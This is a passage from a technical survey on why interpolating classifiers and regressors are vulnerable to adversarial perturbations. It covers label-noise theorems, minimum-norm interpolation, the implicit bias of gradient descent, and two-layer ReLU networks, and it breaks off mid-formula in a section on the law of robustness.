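The balls that Sanyal and colleagues assumed may not exist in real data. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a version that requires neither equally weighted balls nor balls with a single class. There are two true classes, every input has a definite correct label, and the training examples are independent draws whose labels flip with probability $a$ regardless of the input. Choose any bounded, closed region $C$ with positive probability $\mu(C)$, and let $N$ be its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius $r/2$ that together contain it. If

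$$n \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,a}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least $\mu(C)/4$, measured against the correct labels.

The proof loses a factor of two in each of two steps. First, one of the two true classes makes up at least half of the probability in $C$, and Paleka and Sanyal consider only inputs of that class, so the argument still works when a ball contains both classes. Second, they discard every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of that class's probability in $C$. There are at most $N$ such balls, so together they hold at most half of it. Each remaining ball has enough probability to contain a mislabelled example once $n$ satisfies the condition, and that example makes all the ball's inputs of the chosen class vulnerable. The vulnerable inputs therefore make up at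 least a quarter of the probability in $C$, as the theorem states.

If 100 balls cover the entire distribution, the noise rate is 1 per cent and $\delta$ is 5 per cent, the theorem requires about 660,000 examples and guarantees an adversarial risk of at least 25 per cent. A smaller region needs fewer examples but gives a weaker guarantee. If one ball of radius $r/2$ contains 8 per cent of all inputs, then $N = 1$, and with the same noise rate and $\delta$, about 37,000 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 2 per cent.

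Random label noise is almost as damaging as data poisoning, in which an adversary chooses where to place a fixed number of wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal showed that random noise guarantees at least half the adversarial risk that the best poisoner can achieve, if the perturbation radius is doubled and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Real labelling errors are less random, which can make them less harmful. People are more likely to mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images around them. In one of Paleka and Sanyal's constructions, half the probability lies in a few dense groups and the other half in many sparse ones. Noise spread over all the groups makes every interpolator vulnerable. If the same number of wrong labels falls only in the sparse groups, some interpolator has very little adversarial risk, because hardly any probability lies near each wrong label.

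### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the effect of label noise on a synthetic problem. They took one 0 and one 1 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and generated 4,000 training examples by adding independent Gaussian noise to the pixels of one image or the other. They then flipped a chosen fraction of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. Finally, they attacked the network with 400 steps of projected gradient descent at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 64/255.

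When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each digit were nearly identical and the network could not memorise the flipped labels. Training error stayed high, while test and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the examples varied enough for the network to fit all the mislabelled ones. Adversarial error then rose with the fraction of flipped labels, much faster than test error. At a pixel variance of 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label-noise rates while adversarial error jumped.

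The order of events during training supports the same explanation. By iteration 20 the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the flipped ones, and few attacks succeeded. By iteration 160 it had fitted the flipped labels too, and many more attacks succeeded. Sanyal and colleagues also plotted the activations just before the network's last layer. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in this plot, as one would expect if the attacks exploited the memorised labels.

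They repeated the test on all ten digits, giving random labels to varying fractions of the training images and using a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Adversarial error again rose sharply with the noise rate, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. Because both experiments changed only the labels, they are good evidence that memorising wrong labels causes additional vulnerability, but they do not measure how much vulnerability remains when the labels are right.

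Networks with adversarial training memorise somewhat fewer wrong labels. After Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15 per cent of the MNIST labels, ordinary training fitted the entire training set, while adversarial training misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. Randomising 15 per cent of at least 50,000 labels makes more than 6,700 of them wrong, so adversarial training still fitted the large majority of the wrong labels. It also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels, and the network then misclassified similar test images, which partly explains its lower accuracy on unaltered images.

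Paleka and Sanyal trained 34-layer networks to fit CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 exactly, using three sets of labels: the original labels, the majority vote of three human annotators, and labels with random errors at the same rate as the annotators' errors. The annotators were wrong on about 9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images and 40 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images. Random errors caused more adversarial error than human mistakes on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

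If adding errors to 9 per cent of the labels barely changes a network's robustness, the much rarer errors in the original labels are unlikely to be the main cause of its vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that removing wrong labels would not be enough to make networks robust, and suggested that robust boundaries may need to be more complex than those that standard training produces.

### The cost of exact fitting in regression

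In regression the labels are real numbers, and almost all of them contain some noise. Peng and Yang study labels of the form $Y_i = f^*(X_i) + \xi_i$, where $f^*$ is an unknown smooth function and the $\xi_i$ are independent Gaussian errors with variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs fill a $d$-dimensional unit cube without large gaps or concentrations. An estimator is a $\delta$-interpolator if its value at every training input is within $\delta$ of the label, so $\delta = 0$ means an exact fit. The adversary moves a new input by at most $r$ to maximise the squared difference between the estimate at the moved input and the value of $f^*$ at the original input.

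For every $\delta$-interpolator, the worst expected loss over all functions $f^*$ of smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives) is at least a constant times

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} \;+\; n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} \;+\; \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The first term reflects how much $f^*$ itself can change within distance $r$, and the second is the usual cost of learning from $n$ examples. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, had already shown that the best estimator of any kind achieves the sum of these two terms, up to a constant. The third term is the additional cost of interpolation.

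The third term comes from the case where the true function is zero everywhere. The labels are then pure noise, and an interpolator's absolute value at each training input is at least $|\xi_i| - \delta$. The adversary can move from $x$ to whichever training input within reach has the largest error. Peng and Yang also show that the full bound is tight up to a constant by constructing interpolators that achieve it.

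More training data puts more errors within the adversary's reach. For example, if inputs lie on a line of length 1, with $r = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, then about two of 100 training examples are within reach of a typical input, and the larger of their two errors has a median size of about 1.1. With 10,000 examples, about 200 are within reach, and the largest error has a median size of about 2.9. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. For an exact fit, the extra loss is proportional to $nr^d$ while $nr^d$ is small, and once $nr^d$ reaches a constant, the loss no longer shrinks to zero. When $nr^d$ exceeds a multiple of $\log n$, the loss grows like the logarithm of $nr^d$, and an estimator that always predicts zero eventually does better.

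The extra term becomes negligible if $\delta$ exceeds a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is roughly the size of the largest error in the sample. An estimator with that much slack can avoid fitting almost all the noise, so it hardly interpolates. If $\delta$ stays bounded or grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$ by a fixed power, the extra term remains substantial except for extremely small perturbations.

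Peng and Yang's simulations compare methods that differ in how closely they fit the labels. The table gives median losses over 100 repetitions for the function $x^3 - x$, with 80 training examples on the interval from −2 to 2 and a noise variance of 0.5. The first three methods use the same local polynomial estimate, but the second and third adjust it at the training points to bring it closer to the labels.

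| Method | Loss without attack | Loss at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, within 0.91 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Exact fit with infinite weights at training points | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network, exact fit with the smallest weights | 0.823 | 2.639 |

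The third row is the clearest case, because its loss without an attack equals that of the plain local polynomial but its loss under attack is three times as high. The curse of sample size also appeared. For the function $x + \cos(3x)$ at $r = 0.1$, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples reduced the plain estimator's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the loss of the exact fit with infinite weights from 1.233 to 2.246.

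They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 examples. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, ordinary test error rose by 14 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under attack at $r = 0.1$ more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The increase was smaller when the network used all the available predictors, which fits the theory, because examples lie further apart in more dimensions.

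Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. That follows in their setting, where the dimension is fixed and inputs fill the cube, but the guarantee weakens in high dimensions. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the loss stops converging once $r$ is of order $n^{-1/d}$. For 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, this threshold is 0.00002 in one dimension, 0.34 in ten, and 0.996 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, where it covers nearly the full range from black to white.

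### Minimum-norm linear regression

A linear model can be vulnerable in high dimensions even if no training example lies within the adversary's reach. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study linear regression with more coefficients than training examples. Many coefficient vectors then fit the labels exactly, and they analyse the shortest one, $\hat\theta$. The model predicts $x^\top\hat\theta$, so an $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $\alpha$ can change the prediction by up to $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$. The adversarial risk is therefore at least the ordinary risk plus $\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2$, and at most twice that sum.

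Their theorem covers inputs that vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others, which are the conditions for benign overfitting in this model. As $n$ grows, the ordinary risk tends to zero. But if the label noise is not too small, the adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed $\alpha$, even though the true coefficient vector has finite length and is robust.

A simplified calculation shows how fitting noisy labels exactly can barely change predictions on new inputs but make $\hat\theta$ much longer. Suppose there are $D \gg n$ weak directions, each with variance $v$. The weak parts of different training inputs are then almost perpendicular. To fit the error $\xi_i$ in one label, we can add $\xi_i/(Dv)$ times the weak part of $x_i$ to the coefficients, with little effect on the predictions for other training examples. On a new input, these additions mostly cancel,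 and their expected squared contribution to the prediction is about $\sigma^2 n/D$. But they add about $\sigma^2 n/(Dv)$ to the squared length of $\hat\theta$, because fitting noise using directions with little variation requires large coefficients.

With $n = 1{,}000$, $D = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $v = 0.0001$, the ordinary squared error due to noise is about $0.001\sigma^2$. An adversary can raise it to about $10\sigma^2$ with a perturbation of length $\alpha = 1$, while the weak part of a typical input has length 10. If the labels contain no noise, the effect disappears because $\hat\theta$ is a projection of the true coefficient vector and cannot be longer than it.

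We can learn about the decision boundary from the slope of the score here because the low ordinary risk keeps the fitted scores close to the true ones. For a linear score, the input margin is exactly $|x^\top\hat\theta|/\|\hat\theta\|$. If the scores keep their typical size while $\|\hat\theta\|$ grows, the boundary where the score is zero moves closer to typical inputs. Memorised noise therefore reduces the margin in this case without creating islands, since the boundary remains flat.

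Ridge regression penalises the length of the coefficient vector, which shortens $\hat\theta$ but does not always solve the problem. Hao and Zhang prove that if the variances and the true coefficients both decline slowly enough across directions, no penalty keeps the adversarial risk bounded while preserving the rate at which ordinary risk falls. If either declines quickly, keeping only the first few directions can make both risks low. They also extend the vulnerability result to wide two-layer networks whose parameters change so little during training that the networks are effectively linear in them.

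### Why counting is not enough for images

The counting argument has a serious weakness as an explanation of why image classifiers are vulnerable, because a small ball around a photograph may contain almost no probability mass. With 1 per cent label noise, a ball must hold about 100 of the 50,000 training images to contain one mislabelled image on average. At the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit for CIFAR-10, those images would have to agree to within a few brightness steps in all 3,072 pixel values. Photographs do not agree that closely unless they are near-duplicates, and Sanyal and colleagues cite evidence that image classes are well separated in pixel space.

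Paleka and Sanyal raise this objection to their own theorem. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and covering the cube of all possible images with $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 0.1 takes $5^{784}$ of them, or about $10^{548}$. They estimate more roughly that the theorem requires $10^{784}$ training examples, yet label noise visibly increases vulnerability with 50,000. Real images occupy only a small part of the cube, which reduces the covering number, but they calculate that this reduction is not enough to bring the requirement down to 50,000.

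Their calculation uses networks trained on CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise. Adversarial error reached 80 per cent at $r = 0.001$ with a noise rate of 70 per cent, and at $r = 0.004$ with a noise rate of 10 per cent. If images filled a $k$-dimensional region, the covering number would be proportional to $r^{-k}$, and the theorem would predict equal risk for equal values of $a r^k$. Setting $0.7 \times 0.001^k$ equal to $0.1 \times 0.004^k$ gives $4^k = 7$, so $k$ is about 1.4. This seems too low, because CIFAR-10 photographs surely vary in more than two independent ways.

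The argument needs further assumptions, and a sharper proof would not be enough. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, with the true classes divided at $x_1 = 1/2$ and $r$ below $1/4$. They show that a robust interpolator exists with high probability for $1.01^d$ training examples at any noise rate below 1, and that its adversarial risk tends to zero as $d$ grows. For $d = 3{,}072$ that is about 19 trillion examples. Their interpolator is the patched classifier, which is wrong only at the mislabelled points. In high dimensions random points on the sphere are far apart, so hardly any input is within $1/4$ of a mislabelled one.

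Fitting wrong labels exactly therefore does not force vulnerability in high dimensions, and an explanation has to include how networks generalise a wrong label to other inputs. The two-digit experiment of Sanyal and colleagues already suggests this. With a pixel variance of 1, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by less than 64/255 at a given pixel with a probability of about 14 per cent, and at all 784 pixels with a probability below $10^{-600}$. No attack in that experiment could have reached a mislabelled training example, yet memorising those examples made the network vulnerable.

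Paleka and Sanyal illustrate a possible mechanism with data that lie on a straight line in a plane. Suppose all inputs belong to one class, the line has length 1, and ten training examples are mislabelled. If the classifier is wrong only in a narrow spike at each of these examples, about 2 per cent of the line is vulnerable at $r = 0.001$. Now suppose each wrong region is T-shaped, with a thin stem at the data point and a wide bar above the line. If each bar extends 0.04 to either side and lies within 0.001 of the line, up to 80 per cent of inputs are vulnerable to a small upward push. The test error is the same in both cases, because no data lie above the line.

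They looked for this shape in a small trained network. The data had three coordinates: the first determined the class, the second varied a little, and the third hardly varied at all. They drew 50 examples, flipped 10 per cent of the labels, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until it interpolated. In each of three runs, moving the third coordinate by 0.04 one way put almost the entire plane in one class, and moving it by 0.04 the other way put almost all of it in the other class. A change of less than 0.04 in that coordinate could therefore alter the prediction for practically any input. When perturbations of that size stayed within the plane of the data, only small discs around the mislabelled points were vulnerable.

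After this network fitted noisy labels, its output changed greatly along a direction in which the data vary very little, as in Hao and Zhang's linear model. The resulting wrong regions are more like wide sheets alongside the data than small balls around individual points, which is why a few wrong labels can affect so many inputs. A three-dimensional example with 50 points is weak evidence about image classifiers, and no general proof exists for trained networks. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, a training set of size polynomial in the number of units and input dimensions is enough to make every interpolating network vulnerable.

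## Which zero-error classifier training selects when labels are clean

If every training label is correct, a classifier can fit them all without creating islands, so any remaining vulnerability must have another source. One possible source is the choice among the many classifiers that make no training errors. Some keep their boundary far from the data and others do not, but ERM does not rank them because they all have zero training error. The training algorithm and the model's design determine which one training selects. Researchers call this preference implicit bias because it arises without an explicit penalty in the objective.

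### Gradient descent and the largest margin

The best-understood case is a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of $w^\top x$ for a weight vector $w$. If the training data are separable, meaning that some $w$ classifies every example correctly, then lengthening that $w$ lowers the logistic loss without moving the boundary. Gradient descent therefore lengthens $w$ without limit, and only its direction matters for the boundary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, credit Soudry and colleagues (2018) with proving that this direction converges to the one with the largest $\ell_2$ margin, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example.

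This happens because each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to $w$, with the sign reversed for inputs labelled −1, and the weight of a correctly classified example shrinks almost exponentially as its score grows. If two correctly classified examples have scores of 5 and 10, the first has about 150 times the influence of the second. Doubling the length of $w$ raises the scores to 10 and 20 and the ratio to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary still move it, and they push it away until its distance to the nearest examples can't increase any further.

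For regression with a squared loss, gradient descent started from zero converges to the shortest coefficient vector that fits the labels, the solution Hao and Zhang analysed. The preference looks helpful in both cases, because no other linear classifier keeps its decision boundary further from the nearest training example in the $\ell_2$ norm. This advantage can disappear when the adversary's perturbations are limited in a different norm.

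### A large margin in the wrong norm

Suppose there are two training points, $x$ with the label +1 and $-x$ with the label −1. One coordinate of $x$ equals 1, and each of the other 10,000 equals 0.01. Together, the small coordinates contribute $10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1$ to the squared length of $x$, as much as the large one, so $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{2}$. The boundary with the largest $\ell_2$ margin is perpendicular to $x$, at a distance of 1.41 from both points. Gradient descent from zero reaches this boundary at the first step, because every gradient is a multiple of $x$.

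To find the $\ell_\infty$ distance, note that an adversary who may change each coordinate by $r$ can lower the score by $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The distance to a linear boundary is therefore

$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|.$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the same relation to study linear regression under attack. With $w = x$, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is $1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 101$, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.0198. A classifier that uses the first coordinate alone also fits both points. Its $\ell_2$ distance is 1, compared with 1.41 for $w = x$, but its $\ell_\infty$ distance is also 1, about fifty times larger than 0.0198. No linear classifier through the origin can have a larger $\ell_\infty$ distance, because an $\ell_\infty$ change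 of 1 can turn $x$ into the zero vector.

Under the small attack, the first coordinate falls only from 1 to 0.98, while the weak coordinates drop from 0.01 to just below zero. If the first coordinate determines the class, the right answer has not changed and the flipped prediction is a mistake, but if the weak coordinates are equally good evidence, the altered input is ambiguous.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar mismatch for regression. When an $\ell_\infty$ attack is applied to the solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, their upper bound on the additional error grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. The boundary in the two-point example is flat, so only its direction makes it vulnerable.

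### Harm from interpolation without noise

Minimum-norm interpolation can also hurt robustness when the adversary uses the $\ell_2$ norm. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with noiseless labels $y = x^\top\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ has length 1. The inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates, and there are more coefficients than examples. The adversary can change an input by up to $\varepsilon$, but only at right angles to $\theta^*$, so the right answer never changes.

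The training inputs span only some of the directions in the input space. The shortest interpolating vector $\hat\theta$ is the projection of $\theta^*$ onto those directions, which tilts it away from $\theta^*$. Let $R$ be the ordinary risk and $P$ the squared length of the part of $\hat\theta$ that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$. An adversary can add $\varepsilon\sqrt{P}$ to the size of every error, and averaging the squared result gives

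$$R_\varepsilon = R + \varepsilon^2 P + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi} P R}.$$

Suppose there are twice as many coefficients as examples, both numbers are large, and $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The interpolator then has a component of 0.5 along $\theta^*$ and $P = 0.25$, so the ordinary risk is 0.5 and the risk under attack is 0.766. If every coefficient is multiplied by 0.75, the model no longer fits the labels. The ordinary risk rises to 0.531, but the risk under attack falls to 0.728. Shrinking the coefficients moves the component along $\theta^*$ further from its correct value, but it also reduces the tilt, which matters more when an adversary can exploit it. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients less evenly but helps for the same reason. Donhauser and colleagues found that the best penalty for the risk under attack stays above zero even though the best penalty for the ordinary risk is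 zero.

The harm is much smaller than that from fitting noise. In Hao and Zhang's noisy model the adversarial risk tends to infinity, whereas with clean labels the interpolator's $P$ is at most 0.25 in the large-sample limit.

Donhauser and colleagues tested a ridge penalty and early stopping in logistic regression trained on attacked inputs. In simulations with 1,000 examples, 8,000 dimensions and noiseless labels, each method lowered both the ordinary error and the error under attack, compared with training until the margin was as large as possible. Shrinking all the weights equally could not have helped, because it leaves the boundary in place. Early stopping also improved robust accuracy in shallow networks trained to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart on a cleaned version of MNIST. Because the logistic regression was trained against attacks, its results are only indirect evidence about ordinary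 ERM.

### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

A neural network has many more zero-error solutions than a linear model, and some of them may be far more robust than the one that training finds. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that this happens for two-layer networks of the form

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j^\top x + b_j).$$

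Each term is a neuron that is active, and contributes to the score, only where $w_j^\top x + b_j$ is positive. This cut-off at zero is the ReLU activation.

Their starting point is a theorem by Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020). Suppose that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, on the logistic or exponential loss, brings the loss low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. The direction of the full parameter vector $\theta$ then converges to a solution of the first-order conditions for

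$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Any minimum must satisfy these conditions, but other points can too. For a linear model, the minimum gives the largest $\ell_2$ margin, because the length of the weight vector is the slope of the score. In a two-layer network, the slope at an input depends on which neurons are active nearby, so small weights don't guarantee a large distance to the boundary.

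Vardi and colleagues consider $m$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions, all of length $\sqrt{d}$ and nearly perpendicular to one another. If $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, they require $m \le (d+1)/(3(p+1))$, which for exactly perpendicular inputs allows about a third as many examples as dimensions. Each class must make up at least a fixed share of the examples. Under these conditions:

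- Some two-layer network classifies every training example correctly, and changing any of these predictions takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$.
- Every network that training can converge to is vulnerable to a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ at every training example. The same vector, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, works for all of them once its sign is set to oppose the label.

Vardi and colleagues give an intuitive example of how small weights and robustness can conflict. Let $d = 10{,}000$, and let each of 10,000 training inputs have a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 100, in a different position. Half the inputs belong to each class. A robust network has one neuron for each training input $x_j$, with weights $2x_j/d$ and a bias of −1. Perturbing a training input by less than 50 cannot switch off that input's neuron or switch on any other, so the prediction stays the same.

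Halving the weights and setting the biases to zero keeps every training example's score at exactly +1 or −1 and reduces the sum of squared parameters from 20,004 to 10,001. But each input now lies exactly at the threshold of every other neuron. Adding 0.04 to each of the opposite class's 5,000 coordinates, a perturbation of length only 2.83, slightly activates all of that class's neurons, which together move the score from +1 to −1. This example illustrates the theorem but is not a case of it, because it has as many inputs as dimensions, which exceeds the limit on $m$.

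The proof extends this reasoning to all networks that satisfy the first-order conditions. Those conditions make each neuron's weight vector a combination of the training inputs, and Vardi and colleagues deduce that every training score is exactly +1 or −1. They then move an input labelled +1 along the shared perturbation. The neurons that support its class do not become more active. The opposing neurons may start inactive, but they are never far below their thresholds, so a short movement brings them all to the threshold. A further short movement lowers the score from +1 to −1 or below.

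Experiments suggest that the limit on the number of examples is stricter than necessary. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions and with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples. At least 92 per cent of the examples ended with scores close to the smallest in the training set, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ changed the prediction for all of these. In tests with as many examples as dimensions, widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. These results concern training inputs and do not show how robust the networks are on new ones.

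### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) extends the result to new inputs. The data form $k$ Gaussian clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular. All inputs in a cluster have the same label, and the training set contains at least $k(\ln d)^2$ examples, enough to include every cluster with high probability. Networks that satisfy the first-order conditions then have low test error, whatever their width. But if both classes have a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips the prediction for almost every new input. A robust network again exists, with one neuron for each cluster, and flipping its prediction takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$.

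A linear classifier shows where the factor of $\sqrt{k}$ comes from. Let $w$ be the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by $d$. If the centres are exactly perpendicular, the score at each centre is +1 or −1, and the length of $w$ is $\sqrt{k/d}$. Each centre is therefore $\sqrt{d/k}$ from the boundary. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, that distance is 10, although centres of opposite classes are 141 apart. The classifier is fragile because its score depends on all 100 cluster directions at every input, so an adversary can move the input slightly along each of them. Near any input, the robust network's score depends on only one cluster direction. Frei and colleagues prove that trained networks, although nonlinear, are sensitive to all the cluster directions in the same way as the linear classifier.

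When the clusters are tight, the one-nearest-neighbour rule also fits the training set exactly and has a low test error, but flipping its prediction takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$, so exact fitting does not by itself cause the vulnerability here. This rule makes islands around wrong labels, but it is robust when all the labels are right. The fragile boundary is not especially irregular, since even a flat boundary separates these clusters and is just as fragile. The robust network needs a more complicated boundary that bends to stay away from each cluster. This weakens the first premise for clean labels, because exact fitting can produce a boundary that is too simple to be robust.

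The constants in the theorem make its conditions hard to meet. If the centres are exactly perpendicular and the standard deviation is 1 in each coordinate, even two clusters in a million dimensions do not satisfy them. The theorem therefore establishes the pattern only for extremely high-dimensional or very tightly clustered data.

### Changing the activation

If the selection rule causes the fragility, a different rule should remove it while the training error stays at zero. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this by changing the activation on nearly the same clustered data. Their neuron computes

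$$\frac{\max(0,\, w_j^\top x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}},$$

which is the ordinary ReLU when $p = 1$. A larger $p$ sharply reduces the output for inputs that point in a different direction from $w_j$. During early training, ordinary ReLU neurons tend to turn towards the average direction of a whole class. With $p = 3$, each neuron gives more weight to the inputs already closest to its own direction, so it tends to settle on a single cluster.

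Min and Vidal analyse the two classifiers that these tendencies would produce on data whose cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1. When the clusters are tight, the averaging classifier fails at perturbations of about $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ clusters, while the classifier that keeps the clusters separate withstands perturbations up to about 0.71. This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier that labels every centre correctly could withstand larger perturbations at every centre.

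A case with ten clusters, six of them in class +1, shows how the power helps. An attack of length 0.32 on the centre of a positive cluster reduces that cluster's component from 1 to 0.9, and sets the components of the other five positive clusters to −0.1 and those of the four negative clusters to 0.1. The averaging classifier's score is then $0.9 - 0.5 - 0.4 = 0$, which puts the input on the boundary. With $p = 3$ and separate neurons, the attack lowers the score only from 1 to $0.9^3 - 4 \times 0.1^3 = 0.725$.

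The robustness of these two classifiers has been proved, but it is only a conjecture that training finds them. Min and Vidal prove part of the conjecture for simplified data and support the rest with experiments. In 1,000 dimensions with ten clusters, networks trained from very small initial weights ended close to the predicted classifiers, and the network with $p = 3$ was much more robust. When they trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, robust accuracy rose with $p$, and accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher than with the ordinary ReLU. However, the neurons did not settle on individual digits, so the theory explains this improvement only in part.

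Peng and Yang observe that earlier theoretical results on particular interpolators do not rule out more robust ones. Min and Vidal's classifier is a more robust interpolator for clean, clustered data. It does not contradict Peng and Yang's negative theorem about all interpolators, because that theorem concerns noisy labels.

### Few connected regions

Gradient descent also appears to favour classifiers that divide the input space into few regions. Li and colleagues define a classifier's region count as the number of connected regions in which its prediction is constant. Counting these regions in the full input space is infeasible, so they count the stretches of constant prediction along a straight line between two random training images and average over many pairs.

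Three network designs were trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and weight penalties, and larger learning rates and smaller batches produced fewer regions. Across settings, the number of regions correlated with the gap between training and test error, at 0.98 for each design and 0.93 for all three together. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.97 across nine designs.

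For an 18-layer network, lines between random pairs of images crossed an average of about 3.3 regions at the end of training. A CIFAR-10 classifier without training errors must average at least 1.9, because nine out of ten random pairs have different labels and so require at least two regions. The lines therefore crossed only about 1.4 more regions than necessary on average.

Li and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate for two-layer ReLU networks with a squared loss. Along a straight line, a neuron can switch on or off only once, and only if it is active at exactly one end. The number of regions is therefore at most two more than the number of neurons active at the two ends. With more active neurons, the training loss also curves more sharply as the parameters change. They assume that this sharpness settles near a level inversely proportional to the learning rate, as other researchers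 have observed. Under this assumption, a larger learning rate means fewer active neurons and so fewer regions. The bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples, which makes it weak for large datasets.

von Berg and colleagues call a small region count a proxy for a large input margin, but the two can come apart. The linear classifier in the two-point example has only two regions, the fewest possible for two classes, and an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.02 defeats it. The averaging classifier for clustered data also has only two regions when it is linear. A line between two photographs can miss thin regions that lie beside the data, too. Li and colleagues' correlations are with the generalisation gap, so they are evidence that training avoids a fragmented boundary between training images but not that it keeps the boundary far from them.

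### From two layers to deep networks

The theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky applies to homogeneous networks of any depth, so the preference for small parameters relative to the training scores is not limited to two-layer networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the parameters by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. Biases in later layers break this property, but Frei and colleagues cite an extension to a broader family of networks. Li and colleagues cite a proof that Adam and RMSProp, two common variants of gradient descent, maximise the same kind of margin.

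The proofs that this preference leads to fragility are so far less general. Those by Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues cover only two-layer networks with nearly perpendicular inputs or clusters. Real data may sometimes come close to being perpendicular in this way. After Min and Vidal subtracted the average image from MNIST, two images of the same digit usually had a large positive correlation, while images of different digits had a small or negative one. Min and Vidal also applied a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet to a different set of photographs and found that its internal features clustered by class. When they merged the classes into ten arbitrary groups and trained a small network on those features, a larger $p$ again gave higher robustness. This is evidence only about the final layers of a deep classifier, because the 152-layer network stayed fixed.

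The two-layer theory also predicts that one perturbation should work on many inputs and on many separately trained networks, because its direction depends only on the data. Deep networks show both effects, including the transfer between networks that Szegedy and colleagues found. Other explanations also predict transfer, so this agreement supports the theory only modestly. The theory also describes the limit of very long training. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far beyond the point at which practitioners normally stop, and raised the learning rate throughout to get there.

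## Model size and the smoothness of an exact fit

Training can produce a fragile classifier even when the same network could represent a robust one. A model can also be too small to represent any robust exact fit. Fitting $n$ labels usually takes about $n$ parameters, just as solving $n$ equations takes about $n$ unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that if the labels are noisy, fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

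### The law of robustness

The law concerns real-valued scores trained with a squared loss. Labels lie between −1 and 1, and the noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known. No function can have a mean squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new data, so a training error clearly below $\sigma^2$ means that the model has fitted some of the noise. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the score $s$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1. With high probability over the training set, every score that a model with $p$ parameters can represent satisfies

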